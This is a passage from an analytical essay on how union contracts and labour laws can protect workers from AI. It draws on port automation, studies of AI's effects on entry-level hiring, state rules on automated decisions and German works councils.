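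The terminals can't all double their share. Container traffic at the two ports grew by a little over 30 per cent between 2015 and 2021. If all the terminals had automated with the same results and handled the same cargo, total hours would have fallen by roughly 15 per cent. A union that judged automation by the first two terminals would therefore expect too much from the next ten.

When trade doesn't grow, job losses from automation appear quickly. At the Patrick terminal in Sydney, the workforce fell from 436 to 213 within two years of automated vehicles arriving in 2014, according to the UCLA researchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* similarly warns that a rise or fall in trade when a port automates may outweigh automation's effect on jobs.

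Growing trade explains why there was enough work, but not why it paid so well. The PMA reports that average annual pay for Pacific longshore workers rose by 59 per cent between 2002 and 2018, from $107,781 to $171,110, while consumer prices rose by about 40 per cent. Truckers and warehouse workers in southern California handled the same imports, often for low wages. Dockworkers had a contract that reserved the work for them and a union that could close the ports. They also had a pay guarantee for weeks when work was short, although the boom in trade put little strain on it for most of those years.

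Most unions bargaining over AI can't count on growth like this. If software lets the insurer's 60 clerks settle twice as many claims an hour, the insurer needs twice as many claims to keep them all busy, and cheaper processing won't cause more car accidents. At a software company, cheaper code might create demand for more of it. The clause a union needs depends partly on which of these two companies its employer resembles.

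### What an evaluation of AI clauses would have to measure

The dispute over TraPac and LBCT shows how an accurate job count can mislead. Suppose the insurer has a second office with another 60 clerks. AI doubles the number of claims each clerk can settle, so the company closes the second office and sends its claims to the first. The first office still employs 60 people for the same hours, so anyone evaluating that office alone would conclude that AI had eliminated no jobs.

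A useful evaluation would therefore have to follow the work across the whole company and its contractors. For clauses on replacement, it would need:

- hours, headcount and pay, starting at least a year before the software arrived
- the amount of work done, in a unit that stayed the same, such as claims paid
- jobs the employer left unfilled, as well as layoffs
- errors and delays, in case the clause protected jobs at the customers' expense
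- the date and use of each AI system, since a clause can't have protected anyone from software the employer never wanted

Measuring the effects of clauses on algorithmic management requires different records, such as how often managers discipline workers, how much notice workers get of their shifts, how many are injured, and how many successfully challenge a score. Headcount data would show almost none of these effects.

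The hardest part is finding a fair comparison. Unions with the power to win a strong AI clause can usually win good pay and job security too, so their members might do better than others even if the clause had no effect. Contract dates offer one way around this. If the same union represents two similar workplaces, and one contract happened to expire in 2023 and the other in 2026, the first workplace may have gained an AI clause three years earlier for reasons unrelated to its workers' bargaining power. Researchers could compare the two during those years, provided both employers had access to the same software.

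Neither Hertel-Fernandez's survey of union members nor Kresge's inventory of clauses measures effects on jobs, pay or discipline, since neither tracks them before and after an employer adopts AI.

Unions could make such research easier by bargaining for the data. The UCLA researchers had both the ILWU and the PMA on their advisory panel, but still recommended that the ports release more operational data. An AI clause at an insurer, for example, could require the company to record hours and output from the day it gives notice of a new system, in a form both sides agree on. The company and its clerks would then at least have the same figures when the contract came up for renewal.

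## Protecting workers the agreement leaves out

Even complete records of an insurer's hours and pay would leave out the people it never hired. On the docks, most of the money and guarantees went to fully registered union members. Others lost work, or the chance of it, and got little in return.

### Who missed the dock bargains

In 1959 the ILWU and the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA) created a class of partly registered longshoremen in San Francisco, known as B men, who could not vote in the union. The 1960 wage guarantee excluded them, and the text published by the PMA also excludes them from retirement and other benefits, leaving the union to set the benefit amounts. The B men therefore worked under the heavier sling loads with no claim on the fund and no vote on how the union divided it. Those who later became fully registered gained access to better contracts, but casual workers did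 not have that status.

Casual workers also lose work first. Suppose a hiring hall has 100 jobs a day, and registered workers take 90 of them. If new cranes eliminate ten jobs, none are left for the casual workers. People still want these jobs as a way into the industry. When the two sides offered 3,000 casual positions at Los Angeles and Long Beach in 2004, hundreds of thousands of people applied.

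Warehouse workers who packed containers inland, some of them members of other unions, competed directly with the ILA, which used the Rules on Containers to claim part of their work. When warehouse workers pack a 20-ton load, the shipping line owes $112 in royalties to funds for ILA members, and they get none of it themselves.

Most port truck drivers are legally independent contractors, so federal labour law doesn't give them the right to a union contract, and they can break antitrust law by setting their rates together. Smith, Bensman and Marvy (2010) estimated in *The Big Rig* that contractors earned an average of about $29,000 a year after truck expenses, compared with $35,000 for employee drivers.

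Trucking companies usually pay contractors by the load, so a driver waiting at a terminal gate earns nothing. This can put drivers' interests in conflict with those of the clerks inside. If the ILA's rule that a clerk must confirm every truck movement added five minutes to each of six gate crossings a day, a driver would spend another half hour a day unpaid. Drivers might prefer a faster automated gate, but they are not represented in the negotiations.

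The people hardest to count are those who would have become dockworkers if employers had replaced the men who retired. The Pacific coast lost about 5,000 ILWU jobs between 1958 and 1975, mostly in this way. A 20-year-old who couldn't get onto the register in 1970 had lost the chance to work on the docks, but had no contract to cite and no union to file a grievance.

### Lower pay for new dockworkers

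USMX's current Atlantic and Gulf contract pays new workers much less than experienced ones. Under its wage scale, people who start after October 1, 2026 earn $30 an hour, while those with four qualifying years earn $54. The starting rate stays at $30 until the contract ends, so the gap grows.

| Qualifying years | Hourly rate from October 2026 | Hourly rate from October 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30.00 | $30.00 |
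| One | $36.00 | $38.25 |
| Two | $42.00 | $46.50 |
| Three | $48.00 | $54.75 |
| Four or more | $54.00 | $63.00 |

Someone hired in October 2026 who works 2,080 hours a year will earn a total of about $346,000 before overtime by September 2030, while a colleague already at the top rate will earn about $487,000 for the same hours.

Since October 2024, a year has counted toward a new dockworker's next raise only if the worker is credited with at least 800 hours, up from 700. A new hire who gets 780 hours every year stays at $30 an hour and earns $93,600 over four years. With 800 hours a year, the same worker would get the raises and earn $133,200. Technology that removes a few shifts can therefore keep a newcomer at the lowest rate without eliminating anyone's job.

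The union can make a reasonable case for the scale. The lower rate is temporary for people who get enough hours, and $30 an hour is still good pay for a job that requires no degree. Paying new workers less also gives employers less reason to replace them with machines. But the members who ratified the contract in 2025 were voting on a starting rate that would never apply to them.

### AI and entry-level hiring

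Early evidence suggests that newcomers may bear most of the harm from AI too. The most detailed US figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows a fixed group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to AI language models.

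Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. The study reports a 19 per cent shortfall because, from a starting level of 100, young people's employment in exposed jobs fell to 89 when keeping pace with the other groups would have taken it to 110. The same calculation gave 15 per cent in July 2025.

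Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent, so the study finds no widespread job losses. Young people in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them.

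Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the fall. When they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, the gap halves to 9 points and is no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, or AI may have hurt them because they do the kind of work it does well. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT.

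The AI employment gap for young workers is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration.

A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), compares graduates with different majors. New graduates in the most AI-exposed majors were 5 percentage points less likely to start out employed, and their initial earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. A problem affecting all graduates equally would not explain this difference between majors.

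*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, looks at white-collar workers of all ages. It projects the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar jobs forward to the present and compares the result with actual employment. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the economy has about 31.9 million such jobs instead of the expected 33.4 million. The researchers attribute the shortfall to employers not hiring people, not to layoffs.

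The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic-era overhiring as other possible causes. Their figures on job advertisements bear more directly on newcomers. In the year to June 2026, entry-level jobs' share of postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in the economy as a whole. RAISE US was set up to retrain workers for an AI economy, with AI and technology companies among its backers (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026), so it has some interest in a finding that makes retraining look urgent.

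Studies from other countries disagree. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank, that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But firms that used AI intensively had no fewer employees in total than other firms, and fewer people were leaving their jobs. Hiring may have fallen partly because fewer posts became vacant.

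Statistics Canada, however, found little evidence that AI explains the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

The evidence that young people are having trouble getting into occupations exposed to AI is much stronger than the evidence that AI is the main reason. This uncertainty is less of a problem for a union because a commitment to hire can apply regardless of the cause, just as the 1972 Pacific guarantee paid out no matter what had reduced the work.

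### What a no-layoff clause would miss

The insurer with 60 claims clerks could keep a promise never to lay anyone off because of AI and still stop hiring new clerks. If 15 per cent of its clerks leave each year, as before, it would normally hire nine replacements a year. If it hires nobody for three years, 27 people who would have been hired will work elsewhere or not at all.

A union could ask for two other kinds of promise. A staffing floor sets a minimum number of clerks, here 50. An entry-level hiring commitment requires the insurer to hire beginners at a set rate, here one for every two clerks who leave.

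| Clause | Clerks after three years | People hired |
|---|---|---|
| No layoffs | 37 | 0 |
| No layoffs and a floor of 50 clerks | 50 | About 14 |
| No layoffs and one beginner for every two departures | About 47 | About 12 |

The floor preserves more jobs, but the insurer could fill all 14 vacancies with experienced clerks from a competitor. Under the floor, the insurer also hires nobody in the first year, when the office still has 51 clerks. The hiring commitment produces slightly fewer jobs, but it starts at once and reserves them for beginners. A union that wants the advantages of both clauses could combine them.

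Either would be expensive. In the earlier example, AI and a fall in claims reduced the work to what 36 clerks could do. At $30 an hour, keeping 50 would cost the insurer an extra $14,700 a week in wages, or about $764,000 a year. The insurer would probably agree only if the extra 14 clerks did something useful, such as reviewing claims the system had refused, or if the union gave up something else.

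The insurer could also meet a badly worded commitment without training anyone, by counting summer interns or by dismissing each beginner after three months and hiring another. The clause should therefore count only people still employed after a year. It should define beginners by job level and training, not age, because federal law forbids employers to favour younger applicants over people aged 40 or more.

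Such a clause is easy to check because it requires only a payroll list with start dates. Persuading union members to accept a smaller raise in exchange for it is harder, since the 27 people who would benefit can't vote on the contract and current clerks may prefer the money. These clerks still have some reason to care about beginners, because a unit that shrinks from 60 to 37 has fewer people to support the next strike.

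### State laws on automated decisions

Most workers have no union contract, so their protection against hiring or scheduling software has to come from legislation. In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have required employers to give workers written notice of automated systems used for employment decisions and barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that its notice rules would cover even innocuous tools and that its restrictions were too broad.

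The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a revised version, SB 947, in 2026. A companion bill, SB 951, proposed 90 days' notice of layoffs caused by AI. Neither bill addressed employers that simply stop hiring.

California does have narrower rules, which state agencies adopted without a new statute. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have stated that the ban on job discrimination covers automated systems, and employers must keep related records for four years. From January 2027, privacy regulations will require larger businesses to give notice when software replaces human judgement in significant decisions about hiring, pay, work assignments or dismissal. Anyone affected will be able to ask how the system reached its result. Only the state can enforce the privacy rules, so workers can complain but not sue if their employer ignores them.

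Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers and applicants about any use of AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline, and may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect. Individuals who suspect a violation can complain to the state's human rights department and later go to court. The law covers outside applicants, whom unions usually have no right to bargain for.

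New York City has the longest experience with such a rule. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish an annual bias audit of certain hiring software. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers can decide for themselves whether their software falls under it, which makes violations very hard to identify from outside.

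A law's penalties also work only if an agency has time to enforce them. SB 7 would have relied largely on California's Labor Commissioner for enforcement and set a penalty of $500 per violation. The state auditor found in 2024 that the commissioner's office often took two years or more to settle wage claims that the law required it to decide in under five months. Complaints about missing notices for scheduling software would have added to the same backlog. By contrast, a union can choose which cases to take to arbitration and pay for them from its members' dues.

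### Works councils in Germany

Germany gives employees rights over workplace technology whether or not they belong to a union. In any workplace with at least five permanent employees, the staff can elect a works council, which represents nearly everyone except senior executives. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing or using technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers most office software.

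Suppose the insurer's clerks worked in Cologne. Their works council could refuse to accept the weekly reliability score until the insurer agreed on who could see it and what supervisors could use it for. If the talks failed, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair would decide. The insurer couldn't use the score in the meantime, and if it tried, the council could ask a labour court to stop it.

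The employer pays for the board and for the council's other necessary costs. Since 2021, the law has presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI. An American union would have to pay for that expertise itself or win it in negotiations.

The council has much weaker rights over jobs. It can't call a strike or stop an employer from replacing people with software. In a major reorganisation it can usually force the employer to compensate workers who lose out, but this doesn't help people the company never hires. The council's power is limited even over monitoring. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to let a council block employees' voluntary use of ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see the data.

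Works councils also exist only where employees elect them, and they cover roughly two in five private-sector employees. An American state could not easily copy the system, because federal law controls collective bargaining at most private companies. Federal law also bars employers from setting up or financing an organisation that bargains with them over working conditions, a rule Congress adopted in 1935 to stop companies from creating unions they controlled.

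| Protection | Whom it covers | Who can enforce it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union contract | The bargaining unit | The union, through arbitration | Usually the union and the employer share the arbitrator's fee |
| Illinois law | Employees and applicants | The state, or individuals in court | Taxpayers, and people who hire a lawyer |
| California's privacy rules, from 2027 | Workers and applicants at larger businesses | The state | Taxpayers |
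| German works council | Nearly all employees at a workplace that has one | The council, through a board or labour court | The employer |

None of these approaches requires an employer to create entry-level jobs, although a union contract could. For hiring software, the Illinois law covers the right people. For scheduling and monitoring, the works council seems best because it covers workers broadly and can stop a system before it causes harm.

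### Whether strong unions help or hurt outsiders

Economists have long argued that unions protect insiders, the people who already have jobs, in ways that hurt outsiders who want them. When a union raises pay and prevents layoffs, each new employee becomes a larger commitment, so the employer hires fewer. The dock contracts partly fit this description, since members kept their jobs and gained pay and pensions while newcomers found fewer openings.

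In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues studied the spread of industrial robots in Germany between 1994 and 2014. Workers already in the affected factories were more likely to stay with their employers, although often in different jobs. Young people bore most of the loss of manufacturing jobs because factories hired fewer of them, while jobs in services grew. Germany's strong unions and works councils may have encouraged this pattern, but the study doesn't establish that they caused it. The American hiring figures weaken that explanation, because hiring of young people has slowed in occupations where few workers are unionized.

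Unions reply that other employers copy what they win. This clearly happens with pay. After the United Auto Workers won 25 per cent raises from the three Detroit carmakers in autumn 2023, Toyota, Honda and Hyundai announced raises at their non-union American factories within weeks. In *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2021) estimate that union decline explains twice as much of the rise in wage inequality among US men when unions' influence on non-union pay is counted.

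The low wages of many port truckers and warehouse workers in southern California show that this influence can fall far short. Non-union carmakers had to worry that their employees would join the same union, but a trucking company has much less reason to worry about this when its drivers are legally contractors.

AI clauses may also spread less readily than raises. An applicant can compare two hourly rates, but few will choose an employer because it promises 60 days' notice of new software. Even if a non-union company copied that promise into its staff handbook, it could usually delete the promise later, and its employees could not appeal to an arbitrator. Unions do copy AI clauses from one another, which helps people who already have a contract.

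Neither side has tested its case on AI clauses. Researchers could compare beginners' share of new hires at unionised and non-union employers with similar jobs and software. A larger fall in that share under union contracts that protect only current staff would support the insider objection. Researchers could also check whether nearby non-union employers adopted similar limits after a union won an AI clause, and whether they kept those limits when business was bad.
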